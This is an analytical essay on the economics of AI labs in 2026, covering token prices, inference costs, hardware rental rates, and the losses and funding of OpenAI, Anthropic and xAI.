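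How much an ordinary company would pay for AI depends on how much finished work it gets. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release involved about twice as much coding activity as before. A business that pays by the token is charged for the extra activity, but its own customers pay for the releases. Counting releases misses improvements in quality, and each release can also contain more than it used to. But if the pattern holds, many businesses gain much less than their token use suggests, and a large price rise would make them cut back.

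Customers can also switch to open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model so that any company can run it and sell access, which pushes the price toward the cost of the computation. *AI API Pricing October 2026* lists GPT-oss 20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, at $0.08 for input and $0.35 for output. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs slightly more, at $0.10 and $0.50. Labs therefore have almost no room to raise prices for simple tasks. Open-weight models compete less on the hardest work, where customers want the best model and only a few labs can supply it.

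Those few labs compete with one another. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it matched the price of Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. Forkast called this "a calculated defensive maneuver" and argued that neither company wanted a price war while preparing to go public. Identical prices may also mean that neither dared to charge more than the other. The prices stayed equal for less than ten weeks.

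### What the labs did after June

OpenAI made the first large cuts. It sold GPT-5.6 Sol at a promotional $4 for input and $20 for output, less than GPT-5.5, and on 22 September it replaced the GPT-5.6 versions of Sol and Luna with GPT-6 models at half the price or less. On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, a cut of 20%. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at a lower price than its predecessor, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). The price of Sol did not change, according to Stegmüller's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says both models need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks, so work done with Sol may have become cheaper too.

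Forrester had predicted that investors would not tolerate subsidized use once Anthropic sold shares, and that businesses would soon face higher costs. This could still happen, since Anthropic was only preparing to list its shares when it cut the price of Fable. So far, though, competition has affected its list prices more than pressure from investors has.

Google was the exception, doubling the price of Gemini 4 Argon on 1 December to $4 for input and $20 for output. It plans to double the prices of several smaller Flash models on 1 January 2027. These increases end, on dates Google had announced in advance, promotions that gave customers back half of what they spent, but the effect on customers is the same as a price rise. Argon now costs twice as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro for input and two thirds more for output, though it still costs half as much per token as Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

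## How fast the cost of running models was falling

A lab can afford to cut its prices if its costs fall at least as quickly. LeCun accepted that running costs were falling, but "not nearly fast enough". The best available estimate is that the cost of getting an answer of a given quality fell four- to fivefold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. Over the same period, the best model on the market became more expensive to use, because each new one did more computation per task. Whether costs are falling fast enough therefore depends on which models customers choose and whether they pay for the extra computation.

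### What a token costs

The cost of a token comes from a short formula:

Cost per token = hourly cost of the hardware ÷ tokens produced per hour

A lab that rents chips pays an hourly fee, which normally includes electricity. A lab that owns its chips pays for power and upkeep, and spreads the purchase price over the chips' working life as depreciation. If a chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, depreciation comes to $1.14 an hour over five years or $1.90 over three. The owner's estimate of the chip's working life can therefore change the cost of a token considerably.

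Electricity is a small part of the cost of running a model. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, cites measurements of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million output tokens would cost between 1 and 20 cents. OpenAI charges $10 for a million output tokens from GPT-6 Sol.

The number of tokens per hour depends first on the size of the model, because a larger model needs more calculations for each token. Many developers reduce these calculations with a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token. They can also store the model's numbers less precisely, in 4 bits instead of 16, so the model takes up a quarter of the memory.

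Batching, which means answering many requests at once, matters just as much. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model from its memory, and one reading can serve a whole batch of requests. Larger batches make each token cheaper but slow down each user's answer, which helps explain why OpenAI charges more for speed. Requests from customers who can wait are cheaper to serve because they can run on chips that the lab is paying for anyway and that would otherwise stand idle.

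A lab can also store the results of reading a text and skip most of the work when an agent rereads it, which is why cached input is so cheap.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of Nvidia's B200 chip at $9.52 an hour on 28 November 2026. At an invented rate of 2,000 tokens a second, a busy chip would produce 7.2 million tokens an hour.

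| Situation | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chip always busy | 7.2 million | $1.32 |
| Chip always busy, rent 20% higher | 7.2 million | $1.59 |
| Chip busy half the time | 3.6 million | $2.64 |
| Chip busy half the time, model needs twice the computation | 1.8 million | $5.29 |

The formula also gives the speed at which a chip's output covers its hourly cost. At GPT-6 Sol's price of $10 per million output tokens, a B200 at $9.52 an hour has to produce about 264 tokens a second. The figure is about 5,300 for GPT-6 Luna, at $0.50, and 53 for GPT-6 Astra, at $50. These figures leave out input tokens, which bring in money but also take up computing time. Labs rarely disclose how many tokens their chips produce or how much they pay for the chips, so outsiders cannot tell from a list price whether a model sells below cost.

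### How fast the price of a given ability fell

Most studies measure prices rather than costs, because prices are public. The research group Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match an older model's score on each of six tests of AI ability. In March 2023, GPT-4 answered 33% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on that test fell 40-fold per year. Across all the tests and score levels, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. The steepest falls came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI was less sure that those would continue.

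A fall in the price per token can exaggerate the saving, because newer models often write many more tokens to reach the same score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by multiplying each model's prices by the number of tokens it needed to complete a whole test. The paper uses prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and focuses on models that offered a better score or a lower price than any before them. Among these, the price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics.

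The evidence is weakest for software repair, the kind of work that coding agents do and one of the most important uses of the labs' models. The central estimate was a 4.7-fold fall in price, but it comes from only 13 data points, and the plausible range runs from a price increase to a 32-fold fall.

These figures are for prices, which can also fall because sellers accept smaller profits. To get closer to costs, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, whose prices competition should keep close to cost. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell 4.6-fold a year in science and 4.7-fold in mathematics. Cheaper hardware lowered prices about 1.4-fold a year, and better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data, lowered them a little over threefold.

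If open-weight prices are a good guide to cost, prices fell at least as fast as costs. In mathematics, the price of a given score fell 11.7-fold across all models, while the estimated cost fell only 4.7-fold. In science, the two rates were much closer. The margins of error overlap, so the pressure on profits may be smaller than it appears. Still, the pattern supports LeCun's warning, because falling costs do not improve a lab's profits if competitors force it to cut prices just as fast.

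The estimates also assume that customers always switch to the best deal. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model in their science data, not just those offering the best value, the price of a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the data were also consistent with an increase.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, grouped models by market tier and found a slower decline. Du estimated that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models, a fall of 47% a year, and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, a fall of 36% a year. A mid-tier model in 2026 can do far more than one in 2023, so these figures measure the change in price per token for customers who keep upgrading within the same tier.

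Writers on the subject often call all of this "cost". *Photons = Tokens*, for example, describes a thousandfold drop in inference cost, from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens, between November 2021 and late 2024. Those figures are the prices customers paid. The paper lists six causes of the drop, including competition, which lowers prices without making models cheaper to run.

| Study | What it measures | Fall per year |
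|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all models | Price of a completed test at a fixed score | about 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models | The same price, as a stand-in for cost | 4.6- to 4.7-fold |
| Du | Price per token within a market tier | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |

None of these studies uses a lab's own records of what it spends to serve customers. The open-weight figure comes closest to measuring that spending, but its data end seven months before LeCun's interview.

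There is only scattered evidence for the months after that. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post, relays a comparison that Epoch AI published in February 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with 5 million tokens, 88% fewer. The saving in cost may be larger or smaller, because the two models may need different amounts of computation per token.

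### Better algorithms and smaller training runs

Other researchers have measured efficiency in training, where they can count computation directly instead of relying on prices. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. It then estimated that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability fell sixfold each year. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how much ability a model gains from extra computation, which the researchers worked out from three families of Meta's Llama models. The results differed so much between families that the yearly reduction could be anywhere from none to 50-fold.

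Gundlach and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the computation needed to run a model grows with the square root of the computation used to train it. By that rule, a sixfold saving in training computation makes each token only about 2.4 times cheaper to produce, which is not far from their own estimate of a threefold saving from better algorithms.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) compares several such estimates. It cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the training computation needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The paper concludes that training and inference measurements agree. Its inference figure, 3.2-fold, comes from Gundlach and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their result.

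In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), discussed how labs could agree on limits to the pace of AI development. He wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer.

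By a rough calculation, 10^26 operations cost about $190 million, a small sum for a frontier lab. This uses the mid-October rental price for Nvidia's older H100 chip given in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, the work takes 69 million chip-hours. Kaplan nevertheless called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Besides the final training run, labs need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and feedback. The research before a cheap final training run can therefore be very expensive.

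Kaplan's figures are less informative about the cost of serving customers. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, points out that Anthropic did not disclose which new algorithms it had used or how much each one saved. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, replied to backslashN (2026) in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* that "most" models allows for the possibility that the largest, Fable and Mythos, used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov also reduced his estimate of how many parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, are active for each token in an Opus 4 model, from 650 billion to about 450 billion. But to match his figures for Anthropic's gross margin, he then had to assume that its chips worked at about 40% of their capacity, rather than 60% to 70%. Lower chip use can make a smaller model cost as much per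 token as a larger one.

### Why the best model kept getting more expensive to run

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the price of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold in the same data. They explain that a slightly better score can take so much more inference that the total cost rises even though each token costs less.

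On the science questions, about half of the improvement over time coincided with higher spending per test. In mathematics and software repair, models improved almost as fast at a fixed cost as when spending could rise.

LeCun and his critics can therefore both point to real trends. A company that uses AI to sort its mail needs the same ability from a model every year, so its costs fall quickly. A programmer who always switches to the newest model may see no saving, especially since agents use far more tokens per task.

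The 3- to 18-fold range probably overstates the increase for a typical lab. Only a few models set a record on each test, and most requests do not go to a record-setting model at its most expensive setting. The trend also does not hold for every new release. GPT-6 Astra cost customers about as much per coding task as GPT-5.6 Sol, because it used fewer tokens.

### Scarce chips in 2026

Cheaper hardware helped bring costs down for most of the period these studies cover, but some rental prices rose in 2026. *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, a Chinese news report from 钛媒体, lists the increases that Nebius, which rents out AI chips, made on 1 October.

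| Nvidia chip | Old price per hour | New price per hour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |

Nebius also raised the price of one type of server memory by 41% and of the matching processors by 25%. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, took the increases as a sign of a worsening chip shortage. The best evidence for that view is the 17% increase for the H100. Older chips usually lose value when faster ones arrive, so the increase suggests that customers could not get enough of the newer chips.

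These are prices for customers who rent by the hour without a long-term contract, and large labs probably pay less. In mid-October, when Nebius charged $4.50 for an H100, the median advertised price was $3.53 and an index of actual transactions was $2.74. A lab with a long-term contract may not pay more until it renews the contract or needs extra chips in a hurry.

Even if a lab paid the full increase, its costs per token would still fall if its software improved at the usual rate. In the worked example, a 3.2-fold gain from algorithms would lower the cost of a million tokens from $1.32 to $0.41, or to $0.49 if chips were 19% more expensive. Newer chips can also lower the cost per token despite their higher rent. Nebius charges 1.9 times as much for a B200 as for an H100, so the B200 produces cheaper tokens if it is more than 1.9 times as fast.

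Higher electricity prices would change the cost of a token even less. If the price of power doubled, a million output tokens would cost at most 20 cents more at the rates above. A power shortage does more damage by delaying new data centers, because labs need to run more chips to serve more customers.

### How fast would be fast enough

LeCun did not say how quickly costs would have to fall. Where customers pay by the token, at a price above cost, they would not have to fall at all. The difficulty comes from free users, flat fees and price cuts, which let use grow faster than revenue. To keep serving costs at the same share of revenue, a lab needs the cost per token to fall by this factor:

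Required fall = growth in tokens ÷ growth in revenue

The invented lab has monthly revenue of $500 million, serving costs of $320 million and training costs of $400 million. If in one year its customers use ten times as many tokens but pay only three times as much in total, the formula requires a 3.3-fold fall in the cost per token. That growth in use is fast but not absurd, since by Altman's figures the monthly use of OpenAI's top user grew about 8.4-fold a year.

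| Fall in cost per token | Serving cost ($ million per month) | Result if training stays at 400 | Result if training triples to 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1,600 | −500 | −1,300 |
| 3.3-fold | 960 | 140 | −660 |
| 4.6-fold | 696 | 404 | −396 |
| 10.7-fold | 300 | 800 | 0 |

If training costs stay fixed, the lab breaks even if its cost per token falls 2.9-fold, so the 4.6-fold decline for open-weight models would be more than enough. If training costs triple along with revenue, the lab needs a 10.7-fold fall, which is faster than the decline in any estimate that comes close to measuring cost.

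The lab also gets the full 4.6-fold saving only if its customers keep using models of the same ability. If they move to models that need twice as much computation per token, the cost per token falls only 2.3-fold, and the lab loses $291 million a month even if its training spending stays fixed. For this lab, "fast enough" means that the cost of the tokens its customers actually use falls roughly threefold each year, or much faster if the lab keeps raising its spending on training.

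## Whether the labs were losing money, and who covered the losses

LeCun said all of the companies were losing money. In June 2026 that was true of OpenAI and probably of xAI, but Anthropic was in its first quarter with an operating profit. It made a small operating loss in the following quarter. Outsiders cannot check the claim for Google DeepMind because its parent company, Alphabet, does not publish a separate profit or loss for it.

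His next premise, that investors in effect pay for most people's use of AI, fits the companies' accounts less well. OpenAI's investors were covering very large losses, but most of them came from research and training. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid it far more than it spent on all its compute.

OpenAI is a private company, so its figures come from leaks. The blogger Ed Zitron published its audited accounts for 2025 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them. Its 2026 figures come from investor documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained, as relayed in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). To sell shares to the public for the first time, Anthropic had to publish its accounts in a prospectus, which it amended on 2 November 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss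 on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the prospectus's 2026 figures are unaudited.

| $ billion | Revenue | Compute cost | Operating result | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 17.2 (all payments to Microsoft) | −20.9 | −60.4 |
| OpenAI, April to June 2026 | 6.7 | – | −10.1 (adjusted) | – |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | 10.0 | – | −10.9 (adjusted) | – |
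| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | – | loss | −42 |
| Anthropic, January to March 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | −1.7 | – |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | +1.0 | – |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 | −23.3 |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | 33.2 | 18.8 | −1.3 | −104.0 |
| SpaceX's AI division, January to March 2026 | – | – | −2.5 | – |

Some of these figures are calculated from published ones. OpenAI's revenue for April to June is its loss divided by its reported margin, and Anthropic's results for January to March are totals for longer periods minus the later quarters. OpenAI's adjusted losses exclude share-based pay.

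### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's accounts divide its costs into four groups.

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

OpenAI's gross margin was 43% in 2025, up from 28% in 2024. Most of its loss came from research and development, which includes training. Without that spending, OpenAI would have lost $1.7 billion in 2025 instead of $20.9 billion. OpenAI therefore resembles the first invented lab, which made money on its users and lost it on training.

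OpenAI's operating loss grew 2.4-fold from 2024 to 2025 while its revenue grew 3.5-fold, so its operating loss per dollar of revenue fell from $2.37 to $1.60. The eightfold increase in Zitron's headline is a poor measure of how the business was doing. It compares the net losses attributed to OpenAI itself, which rose from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion.

OpenAI's total net loss for 2025, the year it became a for-profit company, was $60.35 billion. Of this, $41.55 billion came from changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants, which give their holders a right to shares. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* points out that this charge used no cash. OpenAI then assigned $21.82 billion of the net loss to the holders of other stakes in the group, which left the $38.53 billion in the headline. Zitron writes that the purpose of this step is unclear. Assigning a loss to other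 owners does not reduce it, so $60.35 billion is the better figure for the whole group. The operating loss of $20.92 billion is a better measure of whether the business covers its costs.

The leak came just before LeCun's interview. In *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, a column published the day before the interview, Garfinkle (2026) wrote that the leaked numbers looked bad by any normal standard but only confirmed what people already assumed. She added that Anthropic's losses and expenses were still unknown. Anyone generalizing about the labs' finances in mid-June had detailed accounts for OpenAI but little more than forecasts for Anthropic.

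OpenAI's losses continued to grow in 2026, though more slowly than its sales. Its adjusted operating loss, which excludes stock compensation, was $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. Including $2.6 billion of stock compensation, the third-quarter loss was about $13.5 billion, or $1.35 per dollar of revenue, down from $1.60 in 2025 on the same basis.

OpenAI's adjusted loss grew in dollars between the second and third quarters, as revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and adjusted costs by about $4.1 billion. Its adjusted losses for those two quarters together were as large as its operating loss for all of 2025. If OpenAI held its costs at the third-quarter level, it would have to double its revenue to break even, even without counting pay in shares.

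The demand for such growth may exist. OpenAI's sales in the third quarter were nearly three times those of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said its business with companies had doubled during the quarter and now brought in more than half of its revenue. The reported figures for 2026 do not separate the cost of serving models from the cost of training them, so it is unclear whether the 43% gross margin of 2025 held after the price cuts of September 2026.

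OpenAI's own estimates of its sales have also varied. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that in October the company put its run-rate revenue at about $50 billion, down from the roughly $70 billion it had told investors a month earlier. Actual revenue averaged $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter. A $50 billion run-rate is $4.2 billion a month, which a fast-growing company might reach soon after that quarter. The earlier figure would have meant $5.8 billion a month.

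### Anthropic's one profitable quarter

Before LeCun said that every company was losing money, The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* had reported Anthropic's forecast of a $559 million operating profit for the second quarter, on revenue of $10.9 billion. Patience wrote that Anthropic would be the first frontier lab to make a quarterly operating profit, but that the company had warned that spending on data centers could push later quarters back into loss.

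LeCun had some reason to discount the forecast, because the quarter was not over and the forecast left out stock-based pay. Even with that pay deducted, Anthropic beat the forecast, making $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion. Its adjusted margin of 19% implies a profit of about $2.2 billion before stock-based pay and similar items, so those items came to roughly $1.2 billion, within the range Rolfes had estimated.

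According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), the second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one of the seven from the start of 2025 to September 2026. LeCun's statement would have been right about Anthropic in the other six.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% to $17.0 billion, but its operating expenses grew by about two thirds, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million.

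One was $5.0 billion of compute it had bought under short-term commitments. A lab that orders capacity years ahead can get a lower price, because the supplier knows it will recover the cost of the building and the chips. If a lab underestimates demand, it has to take whatever capacity is free, and chips were scarce in 2026. Anthropic said its short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If the short-term compute had cost 12% less, the company would have made a small operating profit instead of a loss.

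The other reason was a $2.0 billion charge for Anthropic's program to match employees' donations to charity. The charge used no cash and was unrelated to the cost of running models. Without it, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, cites the prospectus as showing that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts together reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The next table shows how much each of these items alone could have changed the result.

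| Third quarter of 2026 | Operating result ($ million) |
|---|---|
| As reported | −567 |
| Short-term compute 20% cheaper | +433 |
| No donation-matching charge | about +1,430 |
| No price reductions, same use | about +30 |

The last row is the least realistic, because some customers would have used less at the old prices. It still shows that Anthropic was so close to break-even that a price change worth less than 4% of revenue was enough to decide whether it made a profit. A small price increase or cost cut, the two remedies LeCun proposed, would have been enough for Anthropic, but OpenAI would have needed a far larger one.

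Excluding the donation charge and share-based pay, Anthropic's profit rose slightly to about $2.5 billion, but fell from 19% to 15% of revenue. Customers' payments therefore still more than covered the company's cash running costs, including training. But the falling margin is the kind of pressure LeCun had in mind. Extra use had become more expensive to supply while prices fell.

Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is little help in testing LeCun's claim, because about $94.3 billion of it was a non-cash charge for convertible notes and other financing instruments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic had a net loss of almost $42 billion in 2025, nine times its revenue.

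### What Anthropic earned per dollar of compute

The most useful new measure in Anthropic's prospectus is its revenue per dollar spent on compute and infrastructure. That spending includes the compute used to answer customers' requests, so a lab whose revenue exceeds the total is not selling its services for less than that compute costs.

Sacra gives the ratio as $2.08 for the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 for the third. The earlier figures in the table below are calculated from the revenue and compute totals. The last two columns estimate the gross margin under different assumptions about how much compute went to serving customers. These estimates treat compute as the only direct cost, so the true margins would be somewhat lower.

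| Period | Revenue per dollar of compute | Gross margin if all compute served customers | Gross margin if half did |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $0.50 | −101% | 0% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $0.68 | −48% | 26% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.40 | 28% | 64% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.08 | 52% | 76% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $1.72 | 42% | 71% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about two dollars on compute for each dollar it received. It may have been selling below cost, as LeCun says, or it may have been training models that later earned back their cost. Either could explain the gap. Since the beginning of 2026, its revenue has exceeded its compute spending, so it is no longer selling below cost to its customers as a group.

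The table also shows why estimates of Anthropic's gross margin differ so much. Rolfes's figure of 29% counts all compute as a cost of serving customers. Patience, using projections that Anthropic had shown investors, put the margin at roughly 50% in June 2026 and expected it to reach 77% by 2028. Anthropic's third-quarter margin was 85% if only 25% of its compute went to serving customers, and 42% if all of it did. The lower figure also deducts the cost of building future models. The actual margin lies somewhere between the two, and finding it would require a breakdown of Anthropic's compute spending.

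Revenue per dollar of compute spending fell from $2.08 to $1.72, mainly because compute spending grew by about 78% in three months while revenue grew by 47%. Adding back the $600 million of price reductions raises the third-quarter ratio only to $1.78. Some of the compute spending may have been on training, and that part would not reflect the cost of serving customers. But Anthropic attributed the lower margin mainly to the higher price of short-term compute, so LeCun's premise about falling costs did not hold for this part of its supply.

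### xAI and the rented data centers

SpaceX's AI division had an operating loss of $2.5 billion, which makes xAI the second lab, after OpenAI, to fit LeCun's description. The division's finances then changed because it began renting out Colossus, its group of data centers in Memphis.

SpaceX disclosed the terms in the prospectus for its share sale. The news site Your AI Reference (2026), relaying CNBC's reading of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Hill says the deal covers capacity in both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, while the CNBC account mentions only Colossus 1.

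Including Google's $920 million, the two tenants pay $2.17 billion a month, or $6.5 billion a quarter. If neither was paying in the first quarter and the division's other income and costs stayed the same, the rent would turn its $2.5 billion loss into a $4.0 billion profit. The second assumption is generous, because a lab that gives up this much capacity has less for its own models and may build or rent more.

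A profit made in this way would contradict LeCun's words but not his argument, because SpaceX would earn it by renting capacity to Anthropic, and xAI's own AI services could still sell at a loss. The arrangement could also end within three months, in which case SpaceX would lose $15 billion of annual income and Anthropic would lose the capacity.

The rent also moves costs from one lab's accounts to another's. At the full rate, Anthropic pays SpaceX $3.75 billion a quarter, or 38% of what it spent on compute between July and September. The short notice period makes the contract look like one of the short-term commitments that Anthropic blamed for its loss. If Anthropic counts it as one, the rent accounts for up to three quarters of the $5.0 billion. The payments would then explain a good part of Anthropic's third-quarter loss, and also why SpaceX's AI division may have stopped losing money.

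### Where the investors' money went

Investors supplied the labs with enormous sums in 2026, both before and after LeCun's warning.

| Company | Month in 2026 | Amount raised | Company's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| OpenAI | March | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| Anthropic | May | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| SpaceX (public share sale) | June | $75 billion | $1.77 trillion |
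| Anthropic (public share sale) | November | $81.3 billion | over $1.4 trillion |

These five rounds come to $373 billion, although SpaceX also needs money for rockets and satellites. The last, Anthropic's IPO, was the largest in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares were sold at $83 and opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading. Anthropic may not have received all of the $81.3 billion, because its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for existing shareholders to sell shares too.

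Five months after LeCun said the situation could not last very long, investors were still willing to fund the labs. He could still be right, since investors are often most generous shortly before a bubble bursts. There were also signs of caution. Yicai's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026) reported that OpenAI had lowered its target for a new round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it sought from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Even the lower valuation was nearly 50% higher than in March.

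Anthropic has raised far more than it has needed to cover losses, and most of the money is still in the bank. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion since its founding in 2021. Sacra puts the total raised at about $125 billion, less than the company still held. Including an unused credit line, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September. Williams found that only two companies other than banks, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves at the end of June.

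Anthropic's operations added to this cash, bringing in $3.9 billion more than they used in the first half of 2026 and about $2.7 billion more in the third quarter, despite the operating loss. In the first nine months of 2025 they had used $2 billion more than they brought in. This measure leaves out spending on equipment and buildings. It also leaves out the part of staff pay given in shares, which makes the company look better off. Existing shareholders bear that cost, because each new share reduces their portion of the company. Apart from share-based pay, Anthropic's customers were covering its running costs in 2026, including training. The company was keeping its investors' money for the future, mainly for the $895.4 billion it has committed to spend, mostly on compute.

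OpenAI depended on its investors. At the end of 2025 it had just over $50 billion in assets, about half of it in cash. Cape Fear Advisors notes that this cash would have covered roughly one more year of losses at the 2025 rate. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round was for $122 billion. Cape Fear Advisors cites projections that the company would use up $25 billion to $27 billion in cash in 2026 and $57 billion to $63 billion in 2027. If the investors pay the full amount in cash and the projections are right, OpenAI would have about $60 billion left at the end of 2027, enough for roughly one more year at the 2027 rate.

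The projection for 2026 may be too low. OpenAI's adjusted operating losses reached $21 billion in two quarters. Losses and cash outflows can differ, but such a large gap would be surprising. If OpenAI used cash at the rate of its third-quarter adjusted losses, $122 billion would last a little under three years.

So "not very long" means something different for each company. OpenAI could cover two or three years of losses without raising more money. Anthropic's operations needed no outside money at their 2026 level, and its need for investors depends on how much it expands.

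### Investors who are also suppliers

Many of the labs' largest investors also sell them compute, so part of the money they invest comes back to them as revenue.

Microsoft is the clearest case. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI paid it $17.2 billion in 2025, half of OpenAI's total costs. Of this, $10.59 billion was for research and development, which Zitron thinks most likely means training, and $6.05 billion was for the cost of revenue. Microsoft also paid OpenAI $303 million, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, paid it $867 million. Together, these payments made up about 9% of OpenAI's revenue. They are a weak sign of demand if the two shareholders bought the services to support their own investment rather than because they would have wanted them anyway.

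Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank led the $122 billion round. Nvidia makes the chips that most labs use, and Amazon rents out computing capacity. To use invented figures, if a chip maker invested $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spent it all on chips that cost $4 billion to produce, the chip maker would get its $10 billion back and would have paid $4 billion for its stake. A supplier may therefore go on funding a lab after other investors have lost interest, because it pays less than the headline amount and protects its own sales.

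Anthropic has similar arrangements. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites Amazon filings showing that Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and had an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more. Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. A separate company borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips, which it leases to Anthropic. The chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, lenders and Broadcom would take the first losses, along with Anthropic's shareholders.

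LeCun's phrase "funded by the investors" leaves out suppliers and lenders, who also carry part of the risk and have different reasons for continuing. For OpenAI, the phrase is still broadly right about where the money comes from, but it doesn't show whether that money pays for people's use of AI.

### Free users and heavy subscribers

OpenAI supports by far the larger audience, with more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026 according to Sacra, many of whom pay nothing. The 2025 accounts do not state the cost of serving free users, but they do put an upper limit on it.

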